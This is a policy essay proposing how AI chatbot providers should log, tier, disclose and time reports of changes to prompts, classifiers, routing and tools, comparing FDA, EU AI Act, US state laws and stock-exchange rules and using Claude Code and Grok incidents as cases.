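Abraham and Bucknall cite aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices as industries with formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Medical devices are the closest comparison, because US rules cover AI software that changes after it goes on sale. A manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a set of future changes along with the device, in a *predetermined change control plan*.

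FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes what such a plan should contain. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It explains how it will develop and test each one, including the results a change must achieve before release. It also assesses the benefits and risks. FDA recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

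The manufacturer can release a later change without another application if the change is in the plan and passes the agreed tests. Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), in an FDA webinar on the guidance, gave the example of software that looks for possible cancers in images taken with a special drug. The plan allows retraining to make the software faster, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application, but a version for a different dose of the drug needs one because the plan doesn't include that change.

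A chatbot provider could define a class for changes to default reasoning effort in much the same way. The class could cover lowering the default to make answers faster, as long as the system still achieved a minimum score on an agreed set of tasks. If the score fell below the minimum, the change would need its own entry.

Under FDA's approach, a manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new application for a change covered by its plan, but it still has to document the change in its internal quality records. FDA also recommends updating the product's labelling to tell users about changes that affect how they use it. This is a useful precedent for a log that includes every change, even though only some need individual attention.

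The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change is not a substantial modification, and so doesn't require a new assessment, if the provider determined it in advance at the first conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The EU has since amended this article through its Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's published text does not yet include the amendments.

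Akhtyamov argues that a provider could use this provision for a system that edits its own prompts. The provider would describe in advance which edits the system can make and which tests they must pass. It is less clear that a system "continues to learn" when an employee rewrites its prompt, but such an edit might still avoid a new assessment if the provider planned for it in the first one. The Commission must publish guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification (Springlex, *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation*). The AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

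The comparison with general-purpose chatbots fails in two ways. A cancer-detection device has a defined purpose, and its manufacturer can measure how many cancers it finds. People use a chatbot for programming, homework and medical questions, so a change can improve one use while harming another. The FDA also expects planned changes to maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness, whereas chatbot providers often accept slightly worse answers to cut costs or respond faster.

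Device manufacturers and chatbot providers also have different incentives. A manufacturer writes a plan because it would otherwise need FDA's permission for each significant change, and departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. Most chatbots need no permission, so a plan wouldn't spare their providers any approvals. Providers would want to define a class of changes in advance only if a law already required individual entries and the class let them combine some of those entries. Someone other than the provider would also have to approve the classes, because the provider could otherwise define them broadly enough to cover almost every change.

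### Too many entries to read

The strongest practical objection to component logging is that it could bury important changes among trivial ones. Few people will read 1,040 entries a year from one provider, let alone from nine. A provider could comply with the rule and still hide a weakened safeguard by listing it among corrected typos and new product names.

Dividing the entries into tiers solves much of this problem. For example, the provider could give prominent entries to changes that weaken safeguards or add tools, and send them to subscribers. Other changes would get a routine entry in a searchable log, and those within an approved class could share a weekly entry that lists each change with its date. Users can then follow only the major changes, and a researcher who sees scores drop suddenly on a particular day can still search everything.

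But tiers bring back the judgement that the component rule was supposed to avoid, and providers will sometimes misjudge a change. Anthropic would almost certainly have put Claude Code's brevity line in the routine tier. That mistake would have been much less serious than leaving the line out, because anyone investigating the decline could still have found it under its date.

The provider should assign tiers mainly by the kind of change, not by its estimated effect, which the provider can easily underestimate. A rule that every weakened safeguard gets a prominent entry is simpler to apply and audit than one covering every "significant" change, which would let the provider decide that very few changes are significant. The kind of change can still be disputed, because a provider may describe a looser classifier as a more accurate one. The provider should have to use the prominent tier whenever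 the new classifier allows requests that the old one blocked, even if it also blocks some that the old one allowed.

### Hard cases

In an *A/B test*, a provider gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. The log should have one entry for the whole test from the day it starts, listing each version and the share of users who get it. Small tests should be included, because 1% of a service's 50 million users is still 500,000 people, and an exemption would let a provider run dozens of unlogged versions at once. The FDA sets a partial precedent by asking manufacturers to state whether a planned change will apply to every device or only to some, and why. Tests on the provider's own staff don't need an entry.

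Staged rollouts are simpler, since everyone eventually gets the same change. A single entry is enough if the provider adds a date for each stage or service. Requiring a new entry each time the share of users rises, say from 5% to 10%, would discourage gradual release, which is a sensible precaution. *Statement 35*, part of an Australian government standard, requires agencies to introduce new versions of AI systems in phases, for example by splitting traffic between the old and new versions. If the provider abandons the change partway, it should keep the entry and record the withdrawal, because some people used that version.

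A provider shouldn't have to assign an emergency patch to a tier or finish an entry before releasing it, for example when an attacker has found a way around a classifier. But emergency patches shouldn't be exempt altogether, because a hurried fix is especially likely to block legitimate requests. The provider should mark the patch as an emergency when releasing it, then either remove it or assign it to a normal tier once the danger has passed, so that the emergency label doesn't become a permanent exemption.

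Providers discover some changes only after they have taken effect. When a deliberate update contains a bug, as with the one that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, the log should already have an entry for the update. The provider can then add what went wrong and move the entry to a higher tier. If the cause was outside the company, such as a search supplier returning fewer results, there is no earlier entry to correct, so the provider should create an entry when it learns of the change and give its best estimate of when the change began.

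Small edits that are hard to detect individually can also add up to a detectable drop in performance. Suppose each of 20 edits lowers a model's success rate by 0.3 points. Even with 3,750 tasks per version, a test of any one edit would detect the difference only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an edit with no effect. Together, the edits reduce success from 70% to 64%, a drop the provider could detect with about 960 tasks per version. The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the most recent version. A chatbot provider could similarly compare each Friday's system with a fixed baseline from several months earlier.

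Edits can interact in more complicated ways, for example when two instructions that are harmless alone conflict. Paulsen and colleagues recommend assessing each planned change alone, its effect on the other changes, and the cumulative result. This is feasible for a device with three planned changes, which have only three pairs. Twenty edits have 190 pairs, so testing every pair each week would be impractical. The provider can instead log each edit separately, test them all together, and remove edits one at a time to find the cause if the combined result is worse.

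A provider should leave deployers' prompts out of its log. It may serve thousands of businesses, each of which can rewrite its prompt at any time and may consider it confidential. But the provider should log any change to how its own instructions combine with the deployers', since such a change could affect all of them at once. Each deployer should keep its own record if it has legal duties to its users, as the seller of a CV-screening product would under the EU's high-risk rules.

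### A decision procedure

A provider could apply these rules to each change in the following order:

1. Check whether the change affects the weights, what the model reads or can do, how much it computes, or how the system selects, screens and delivers answers. If it does none of these, it needs no entry. A corrected typo in a system prompt counts, because it changes the text that the model reads, but a corrected typo in a programmer's private notes does not.
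2. Check whether anyone outside the company can receive the changed version. If so, the change needs an entry, even if it is part of a small A/B test.
3. Identify who made the change. The provider logs its own changes, and those of its suppliers once it learns of them. Deployers keep records of their own prompts and settings.
4. Use a prominent entry if the change allows requests that a safeguard previously blocked, gives the model a new tool or wider permissions, changes which model answers a request, or alters the weights. Run the relevant safety tests as well.
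5. If none of these applies, check whether the change fits a class that someone outside the company has approved, and whether it passed the tests for that class. If it did, include it with its date in the weekly batch entry.
6. Give every other change a routine entry of its own.
7. Regularly compare the whole system with a fixed earlier version. If this comparison or a later investigation finds a significant effect, move the entries responsible to the prominent tier.

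Suppose a provider makes 20 changes in a week. Thirteen fit approved classes and share one batch entry in the log. Five are ordinary prompt or search changes, and each gets a routine entry. The other two, one adding a tool and one loosening a classifier, each get a prominent entry. The log gains 8 entries and lists all 20 changes with their dates, while someone who subscribes only to prominent entries receives 2 notices.

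## What a log entry should say and what it may withhold

A log entry is useful if someone with a problem can tell from it whether the change could be the cause. On 16 April 2026, the day Claude Code got its brevity line, Anthropic's *Changelog* for the product listed more than 30 changes but did not mention the system prompt. The listed changes included that pressing Ctrl+U now cleared everything the user had typed, and that plan files now took their names from the user's prompt.

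One item from the same day shows that Anthropic can write a good entry. Anthropic wrote that it had removed a limit on repeated connection attempts, which it had added in the previous day's version, because the limit turned long waits into outright failures. That one sentence includes the component, the earlier version and the reason for the change.

### Nine fields

The *component* should come from a fixed list, so that a researcher can search for retrieval changes alone. The *identifiers before and after* show how large the change was and let someone recreate the earlier set-up. For a system prompt, these would be two version numbers, each with the exact prompt text attached.

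Most readers will use the *models and surfaces affected* to rule a change out. A surface is a place where people use the model, such as an app, the API or a cloud host. Readers can use the *share of traffic* to rule out more changes. A change that reached 2% of sessions can lower a product's overall success rate by at most 2 percentage points, even if all of those sessions failed, so it can't explain a 5-point fall.

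*Start and end times* need an hour and a time zone, because a date alone would not distinguish two changes made on the same day. xAI gave both for the Grok edit of May 2025, so readers could compare the time of the edit with that of the first strange replies.

If a log entry doesn't give the *reason* for a change, readers have to guess it. In September 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compared Anthropic's published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The new prompt had a long section against reproducing lyrics, which appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. He may well be right, but readers can't confirm it from the prompt's text.

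The *tests run* field should give the size and result of each test. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newest models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes a staff member as saying that long lists of examples constrain these models. According to *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* (Ashley, 2026), Anthropic reported no measurable loss on its internal coding evaluations. Small tests often miss real losses, so "no measurable loss" means little unless the entry also gives the smallest loss the tests could have detected.

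Under *effect on published safety claims*, the provider has to name the affected figures in its system card, the document that reports its safety tests, because one change can make some figures obsolete and leave others intact. Abraham and Bucknall point out that some dangerous-capability figures in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Loosening a classifier would not change a result that Anthropic obtained without it, but could easily make a refusal rate in the same card wrong.

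The last field, *rollback*, records whether the provider has undone the change, which version it restored and whether users can undo the change themselves. A later item in Claude Code's notes does this well by including the command for switching back. Anthropic had moved saved choices of Fable 5.1 to the more general name "fable", immediately on individual plans and only with the organisation's permission on business plans.

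### A full entry for the brevity line

Most of the entry below comes from the account that Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, three days after it removed the line.

| Field | Entry | Missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Component | System prompt | Nothing |
| Identifiers before and after | Before: no numerical limit. After: at most 25 words between tool calls, and 100 in final answers "unless the task requires more detail" | Version numbers for the two prompts, and the text of other prompt changes made around the same time |
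| Models and surfaces | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code; not the API | Whether the line also reached the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork |
| Share of traffic | Unknown | The whole field |
| Start | 16 April 2026, with the release of Opus 4.7 | The hour, and the first version of Claude Code that had the line |
| End | 20 April 2026, in version 2.1.116 | The hour, and how many people kept using older versions |
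| Reason | Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which uses more tokens | The saving Anthropic expected |
| Tests run | Before release: several weeks of testing with no regressions. Afterwards: a 3% drop on one evaluation for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Names and sizes of the evaluations, the result for Sonnet 4.6, and whether 3% means percentage points |
| Effect on safety claims | None reported | Whether Anthropic checked |
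| Rollback | Anthropic removed the line | Whether the other prompt changes stayed |

The gap under "surfaces" is there because Anthropic's account covers three faults together. Anthropic names the affected products as Claude Code, the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Cowork (a product for office work), but doesn't say which fault affected which product. A business that had built an agent with the toolkit still can't tell whether the word limit applied to its agent.

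The end date is uncertain because anyone who did not install the update on 20 April probably kept the brevity line for longer. The prompts in Piebald's *Claude Code system prompts*, a public collection maintained by a software company, come from the program that users install on their own computers. For such software, the entry should give the version number as well as the time, because the version determines which prompt a user has.

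Two blog posts about leaked source code partly supply the missing reason. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), dated 1 April, reports that Anthropic's employees already had the 25-word and 100-word limits, while the public version only told the model to be extra concise. *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* reports that the limits cut output tokens by about 1.2%. Both are personal blogs, and the figure is for the internal version. If the figure is roughly right, a log entry on 16 April would have shown that Anthropic had little to gain from the line.

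Anthropic could have completed every field on the first day except the end time, the later test result and the rollback.

### What providers publish now

After the Grok incident of May 2025, xAI said it would start publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, according to the news report *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. xAI says the collection covers its chat assistant and the bot that answers people on X. GitHub keeps a dated record of every edit, so readers can compare versions line by line. *Who Controls the Conversation* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces edits from 9, 12 and 15 July 2025, which suggests that xAI sometimes published changes quickly.

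xAI's published record of Grok's prompts was incomplete when Grok began posting antisemitic replies on 8 July 2025. Two days later, Willison looked through the published prompt and guessed that the cause was a passage telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 12 July, xAI blamed different lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Those lines were missing from the published prompts, so even a careful reader like Willison had picked out the wrong passage. He noted that xAI updated the collection by hand and recommended a system that would publish each prompt automatically when it went into use.

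Anthropic's published prompts are dated and go back to July 2024, but they cover only part of what its models read. Anthropic says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses in chats with web search. The collection also leaves out the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork.

The published prompt also seems to omit other instructions used in the chats it covers. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions. The model described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to separate blocks that follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

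The omissions had a practical effect in April 2026. Willison compared the published chat prompt for Opus 4.7 with the previous one and noticed a new, mild request for focused and concise answers. Claude Code got its much stricter word limits with the same model, but Anthropic's collection did not show them. Anthropic also keeps separate notes for its developer platform, its apps and Claude Code, so anyone who wants a full history of changes must check all three.

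OpenAI's release notes are better at announcing features than at recording changes. In 2025 they gave ChatGPT's old default thinking time in brackets, and the vague notice of August 2026 did not mention search. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products, which excludes OpenAI and, less fairly, xAI. He also quoted a public rule from the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's programming product, that tells the model not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. The rule does not include an explanation of why OpenAI needed it.

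Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers published release notes, but only three or four documented changes to the behaviour of an existing version (the paper's text and its score give different counts). Two flagged changes relevant to safety, and two offered a feed that software can read. Of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API, only Mistral included chatbot updates in its notes for developers. OpenAI scored highest on their scorecard, with 23 of 37 points.

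Abraham and Bucknall report that the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, also found disclosure after release to be one of the weakest areas. The Index covers much more than change logs, so Abraham and Bucknall's own narrower scores are better evidence on this point.

### Who needs to see what

The case for secrecy is easier to judge once it is clear who would read each part of an entry.

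| Reader | What they use the log for | What they should get | What the provider may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Finding out whether a change could explain what they saw | All nine fields, with the prompt text by default | Details that would help someone evade a safeguard |
| Deployers | Deciding whether to retest a product or switch versions | The public entry, sent directly to them, and an identifier in every response | Other customers' settings |
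| Auditors | Checking that entries are accurate | Complete files, test results and internal release records | Personal data that the audit doesn't need |
| Regulators | Deciding whether the provider still meets its legal duties | Prominent entries in full, and the power to demand the rest | Nothing relevant to those duties |

Deployers need the identifier to match the log to their own records. Suppose a bank finds 40 bad answers from last month. If each stored answer includes the number of the configuration that produced it, the bank can see in minutes whether all 40 came after the same change. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a similar system for public agencies, in which each prompt would have a version number and a recorded reason for every edit, and audit logs would link an output to the exact prompt behind it.

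Regulators should have the power to see everything relevant but should not routinely keep copies. A government store of every large provider's classifiers would be a strong target for thieves, and officials can usually inspect files at the company. System prompts are less sensitive, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to send theirs to the AI Office.

The public entry should also show where the provider has withheld something, why and until when. Otherwise, an empty field for test results could mean that the provider ran no tests, withheld the results or forgot to fill it in.

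### Fixing the content now and revealing it later

A provider can keep a prompt secret today and still prevent itself from rewriting history. It does this with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Under the common formula SHA-256, the word "hello" produces 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" produces 64 beginning 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash. The procedure has five steps:

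1. The provider saves an exact copy of the new prompt.
2. It generates a long random string and attaches it to the copy.
3. It calculates the hash of the two together and publishes the hash in the log entry.
4. On an agreed date, it releases the prompt and the random string, either to everyone or only to an auditor.
5. The reader calculates the hash again. If it matches the published one, the text is the one the provider had saved.

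The random string matters when the secret is easy to guess. If a provider hashed only a classifier threshold, set to two decimal places between 0.00 and 1.00, anyone could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matched. Hashing the threshold together with a long random string makes this impossible in practice.

A match proves that the content existed in exactly that form when the provider published the hash. The proof holds only if someone else, such as an archive or an auditor, recorded the hash at the time, because a provider that controls its own log could later replace both the text and the hash.

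A matching hash doesn't prove that the provider served the prompt to anyone. A dishonest provider could publish the hash of a harmless prompt and use another one, which outside checks would have to catch. It could also publish hashes of a strict prompt and a lax one, then reveal whichever looked better. The rule should therefore allow one hash per change and require the provider to eventually reveal the file and random string behind every hash. If the provider says it has lost either, the regulator should treat the entry as false, because otherwise a provider could easily avoid embarrassment by losing files.

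A provider that hashes a whole prompt has to reveal all of it or none of it. Claude Code had more than 110 separate pieces of prompt text in April 2026, according to Piebald. If Anthropic hashed each piece with its own random string, it could reveal the pieces that set word limits without revealing a passage about malicious requests.

For a classifier, the hash has to cover the threshold and the surrounding code as well as the weights. A provider that hashed only the weights could raise the threshold without changing the hash. The provider would normally reveal the hashed material to an auditor and never to the public.

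Abraham and Bucknall report that Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. A researcher can record the hash with a test result and request the same version a year later. The researcher still relies on Replicate to run the files that match the hash, so Abraham and Bucknall slightly overstate the case when they say the researcher can verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. Still, Replicate's system shows that a hosting company can give every configuration a permanent and exact name.

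Together AI, another hosting company, discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. A host can store each weight in 16 bits (a format called BF16) or in 8 bits (FP8). A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes in BF16 and 100 in FP8, so FP8 is much cheaper to run, but the rounding can alter the answers. Together AI labels OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b as MXFP4, a format with roughly 4 bits per weight. Groq serves the same weights but doesn't disclose the precision. The other five hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined don't disclose precision either. In a log entry, "BF16 to FP8" would fully identify the formats before and after a change. Publishing this label takes almost no effort and gives an auditor a definite claim to check, though the label alone doesn't prove anything.

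### Does disclosure help attackers?

According to Neumann and colleagues, providers keep prompts secret to protect their methods, to prevent attacks that slip hostile instructions into what the model reads, and to stop users from finding ways around safeguards. Only the first reason is purely commercial. Abraham and Bucknall don't weigh the security risk of their proposal, and that risk varies greatly between components.

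The security argument for withholding is weakest for system prompts that users already have on their computers. Piebald updates its collection of these prompts within minutes of each Claude Code release, so a capable attacker gains almost nothing from an official copy. Ordinary users gain more, because even a dedicated outside project can miss prompts. In June 2026, Piebald expanded its list from 350 prompts to 515, with a history covering 216 versions.

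Publishing prompts that stay on a provider's servers would save an attacker some work, because they are harder to get. But people regularly persuade models to reveal such prompts, so a safeguard that depends on keeping them secret is weak. Babuschkin of xAI wrote in 2025 that the company deliberately did not protect Grok's prompts because users should be able to see what xAI asks the model to do. A provider should be able to withhold a specific line, such as a warning about a newly discovered trick, and publish the rest.

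The case for secrecy is strongest for *safety classifiers*. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could test many rewordings of a blocked request offline, where the provider can't detect the attempts or close the account. Only auditors should therefore receive the weights, the training examples and the exact threshold. The public entry can still give the date of the change, the subject area, whether the classifier became stricter or looser, and approximate rates of false positives and false negatives.

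Even a short entry about a classifier change would tell attackers when to try again, but they can already find that out by sending requests and watching for refusals, which is why Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards. The people whom a looser classifier puts at risk can't easily find out. There is more reason to withhold details about a patch that blocks a specific attack, because they could help attackers wherever the patch has not yet arrived, such as on cloud hosts that update later. The provider should publish a short entry at once and withhold the attack technique until every host has the fix.

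Providers already disclose much about changes to *tool access*. Anthropic's notes for Claude Code on 17 April 2026 describe several security fixes, including one for a flaw that let a forbidden command past the user's rules if it was wrapped in another command. An attacker could have used that description against people who had not updated. Anthropic published it anyway, presumably because users needed a reason to update, and many software companies also describe flaws once a fix is available. Providers should keep unfixed flaws out of the public log.

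The people most likely to exploit a log entry about *retrieval* are website owners who want chatbots to cite them. Exact ranking rules would help them fill the results with pages written to rank highly. "We changed search supplier" or "we excluded this website" helps them much less, and those are the facts a researcher needs. If a contract makes the supplier's name confidential, the provider can give auditors the name and tell the public only that the supplier changed.

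*Routing* needs the same division as classifiers when it acts as a safeguard. Details of ordinary routing, compute budgets and context handling have little value to an attacker. A competitor might learn something about costs from the share of questions that go to a cheap model, so a provider could reasonably publish a range, such as 70% to 80%. The provider has no good security reason to hide that the default thinking time fell or that the product now deletes older reasoning.

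## How soon a change must be reported

If a provider publishes a log entry only after undoing the change, even a complete entry is little help to someone whose product the change broke. Abraham and Bucknall propose a fixed reporting window but don't say how long it should be. A sensible length depends mainly on how long changes last and which event starts the window.

### What a delay costs

Let *L* be the number of days a change stays live, *W* the length of the reporting window in days, and *r* the number of requests the change affects each day. Suppose the window starts at deployment and the provider discloses on the last permitted day. The number of affected requests it serves before disclosure is then:

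r × min(L, W)

The term min(L, W) is the smaller of L and W. For example, if a change affects 1 million requests a day and lasts 4 days, a 3-day window means the company handles 3 million of the 4 million affected requests before anyone outside it knows about the change. With a 15-day or 90-day window, it handles all 4 million first, but the 90-day window makes people who want to explain a past failure wait much longer.

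The share of changes that the provider has already reversed by the time disclosure is due is P(L < W), the probability that a change's lifetime is shorter than the window. To calculate it, one has to assume something about lifetimes. The simplest assumption is that a provider is equally likely to reverse a change on any day, however long the change has been live. Lifetimes then follow an *exponential distribution*, and if they average 10 days, the share is:

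P(L < W) = 1 − e^(−W/10)

| Reporting window | Changes already reversed at disclosure | Average affected requests before disclosure, at 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 1.0 million |
| 3 days | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 15 days | 78% | 7.8 million |
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 10 million |

The 10-day average and the shape of the distribution are both assumptions. Providers probably keep many changes permanently. If half of all changes were permanent and the rest lasted 10 days on average, the shares for windows of 1, 3 and 15 days would fall to about 5%, 13% and 39%. But the earlier, higher figures are a better guide for the changes that providers reverse. These include many of the changes that users most need to know about, because providers rarely undo a change that works well.

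The formula is also accurate only if a change affects the same number of requests every day, which isn't true of a staged rollout. If a service with 10 million daily requests applies a change to 1% of its traffic for three days before disclosing it, the change affects 300,000 requests in that time, compared with 30 million for an immediate full release. Anthropic now says it will use gradual rollouts and soak periods (trial periods before full release) for any change to Claude Code that might make it less intelligent. If it published an entry at the start of each rollout, most users could read about a change before they got it.

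### Three windows applied to Claude Code

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Anthropic explained all of them on 23 April, which was 50, 28 and 7 days after they began. The table shows what would have happened if Anthropic had instead disclosed each change on the last day of a reporting window that started at deployment.

| Change | 3-day window | 15-day window | 90-day window |
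|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from 4 March | Due 7 March, 31 days before the reversal | Due 19 March, 19 days before the reversal | Due 2 June, 56 days after the reversal |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning, from 26 March | Due 29 March, 12 days before the fix | Due 10 April, the day of the fix | Due 24 June, 75 days after the fix |
| Length limit in the system prompt, from 16 April | Due 19 April, 1 day before removal | Due 1 May, 11 days after removal | Due 15 July, 86 days after removal |

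A 15-day window would not have helped users affected by the length limit, because the entry would have been due 11 days after Anthropic removed the limit and 8 days after its voluntary explanation. A 90-day deadline would have fallen after the voluntary explanation in all three cases.

The three lifetimes total 53 days. A 3-day reporting window would have left users uninformed for 9 of those days, and a 15-day window for 34. Even 3 days is too long for some faults, such as the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, which lasted only hours.

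The 50-day figure for the effort setting overstates the delay, because Anthropic announced that change inside the product at the time. Most users kept the lower setting anyway, so disclosing a change right away doesn't guarantee that people will act on it, but those who notice worse results will know which setting to try.

Needing time to write an entry is a weak reason for providers to delay reporting a deliberate change. Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks before release, so it could easily have had an entry ready for 16 April.

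### Which event starts the window

If the reporting window starts at deployment, even an honest provider can't comply when nobody has noticed the bug. With a 3-day window, Anthropic would have had until 29 March to report the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, but it didn't know by then that the bug existed. In such a case, a regulator would have to either punish the provider for ignorance or overlook the breach.

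If the window starts when the provider confirms the cause, the report can come too late. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug. If it did so on 10 April, the day it released the fix, its report would have been due on 13 April, after the problem was over. The provider also has some control over when the window starts, because it decides when its investigation is finished.

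Discovery comes earlier than confirmation but is hard to date. Anthropic was already looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March, before the bug existed. Discovery of the bug could mean the first complaint it caused, the first one an engineer took seriously, or the first time someone reproduced the fault. A discovery rule can also reward a provider for poor monitoring, because a company that doesn't look for faults finds fewer.

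The best solution is to start the reporting window at different points for deliberate changes and unintended effects. For a deliberate change, it should start when the first person outside the company can receive the change. For an unintended effect, it should start when the provider has good reason to believe something is wrong, even if the cause is not yet known.

A router under continuous training has no clear deployment date, so the provider could report at fixed intervals, for example by publishing each week the approximate share of requests that went to each model.

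### Deadlines for incidents

Existing AI laws set their shortest reporting deadlines for incidents, meaning events that have caused or could soon cause serious harm. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours.

The Code of Practice published by the European Commission sets four reporting deadlines, depending on the harm. The EU's AI Act sets separate deadlines for high-risk systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* summarises those deadlines.

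| Rule | Incident | Deadline | The window starts when the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovers it |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determines that it has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| California and New York | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovers the risk |
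| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| EU high-risk rules | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a possible death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becomes aware of it |

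New York's wording handles slow investigations better than California's, because a developer can't safely wait for its own formal finding if it already has enough evidence for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The law joins these two starting points with "or" and doesn't say that the earlier one applies, though that is clearly the more sensible reading. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

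The difference between 72 hours and 15 days probably has more to do with politics than with how long a report takes to prepare. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had a 72-hour window. California's legislature left the 72-hour window out of SB 53. New York later adopted much of California's text but not its 15-day window.

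These deadlines are poor models for a change log in one important respect, because the reports go to governments. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and plan to release only anonymised, combined information once a year. A developer could report an incident within 24 hours, and its customers might never learn which product was involved. The Claude Code changes would not have triggered any of the deadlines in the table, since these laws don't cover slower or less accurate programming help.

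The European rules are more useful as a model for reporting when the facts are incomplete. A provider of a high-risk system can send an initial report and add to it later. Under the Code, a provider with an unresolved incident must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The provider records in the report anything it doesn't know, and it can give approximate start and end dates for the incident.

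The Code also notes that by the time a provider learns of an incident, information about its causes may already "be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". This is a good reason for companies to log every change when they deploy it, even if it seems harmless.

### Deadlines for changes

The deadlines for reporting changes apply only to changes that meet the legal tests for a substantial or material change, and most edits to the deployment layer don't meet them. Where the deadlines do apply, some fall before release.

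| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment |
| California and New York | Material change to a large developer's safety framework | 30 days |
| California and New York | Summary of a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
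| EU Code | Updated Model Report for a deliberate change to a model | Complete before release |
| EU Code | Updated Model Report for any other reason | A "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the reason |
| EU Code | Delivery of an updated Model Report or Framework to the AI Office | 5 business days after internal approval |
| EU Code | Regular update for the most capable models | Every six months, with exceptions |

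In the EU, a deliberate change could be live for one to three weeks before the regulator sees the full risk assessment. The provider has to finish the assessment and its updated report before release, but it then has 5 business days to give the AI Office access to the report. This extends to up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay.

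The 30-day rule for safety frameworks leaves a similar gap. Suppose that on 1 June a large developer weakens its promise about filtering dangerous requests and loosens the classifier. It could wait until 1 July to publish the new framework and its justification.

The periodic summaries from developers in California and New York concern catastrophic risks from models that the companies use internally, so they wouldn't list ordinary changes to public products. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, while in New York the state office has to agree to the schedule.

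### How US stock exchanges report changes

Financial regulators have dealt with a closer version of this problem. *Regulation SCI* ("systems compliance and integrity") covers the computer systems of US stock exchanges, clearing agencies and certain other trading businesses. eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014), a continuously updated online copy of the rules, gives separate schedules for reporting system changes and faults.

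An exchange must send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a report on material changes no later than 30 days after each quarter ends. The report describes changes that are completed, under way or planned, with dates. It covers the previous, current and following quarters, so a report due on 30 April would normally include changes planned for July. If the exchange later finds a material error or omission, it must promptly send a correction.

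This gives the SEC months of warning about a large planned upgrade but can give it late notice of a small, unplanned change. If an exchange files on 30 January and makes an unplanned change the next day, it can wait 89 days, until 30 April, to report it. On the same schedule, Anthropic would have had to report Claude Code's length limit by 30 April, 10 days after removing it. If Anthropic had filed that report before 16 April, the limit would have gone into the next one, due on 30 July. If companies filed on the last permitted day, and unplanned changes were spread evenly over the year and lasted 10 days on average, nearly 90% of those changes would be gone before the SEC read about them.

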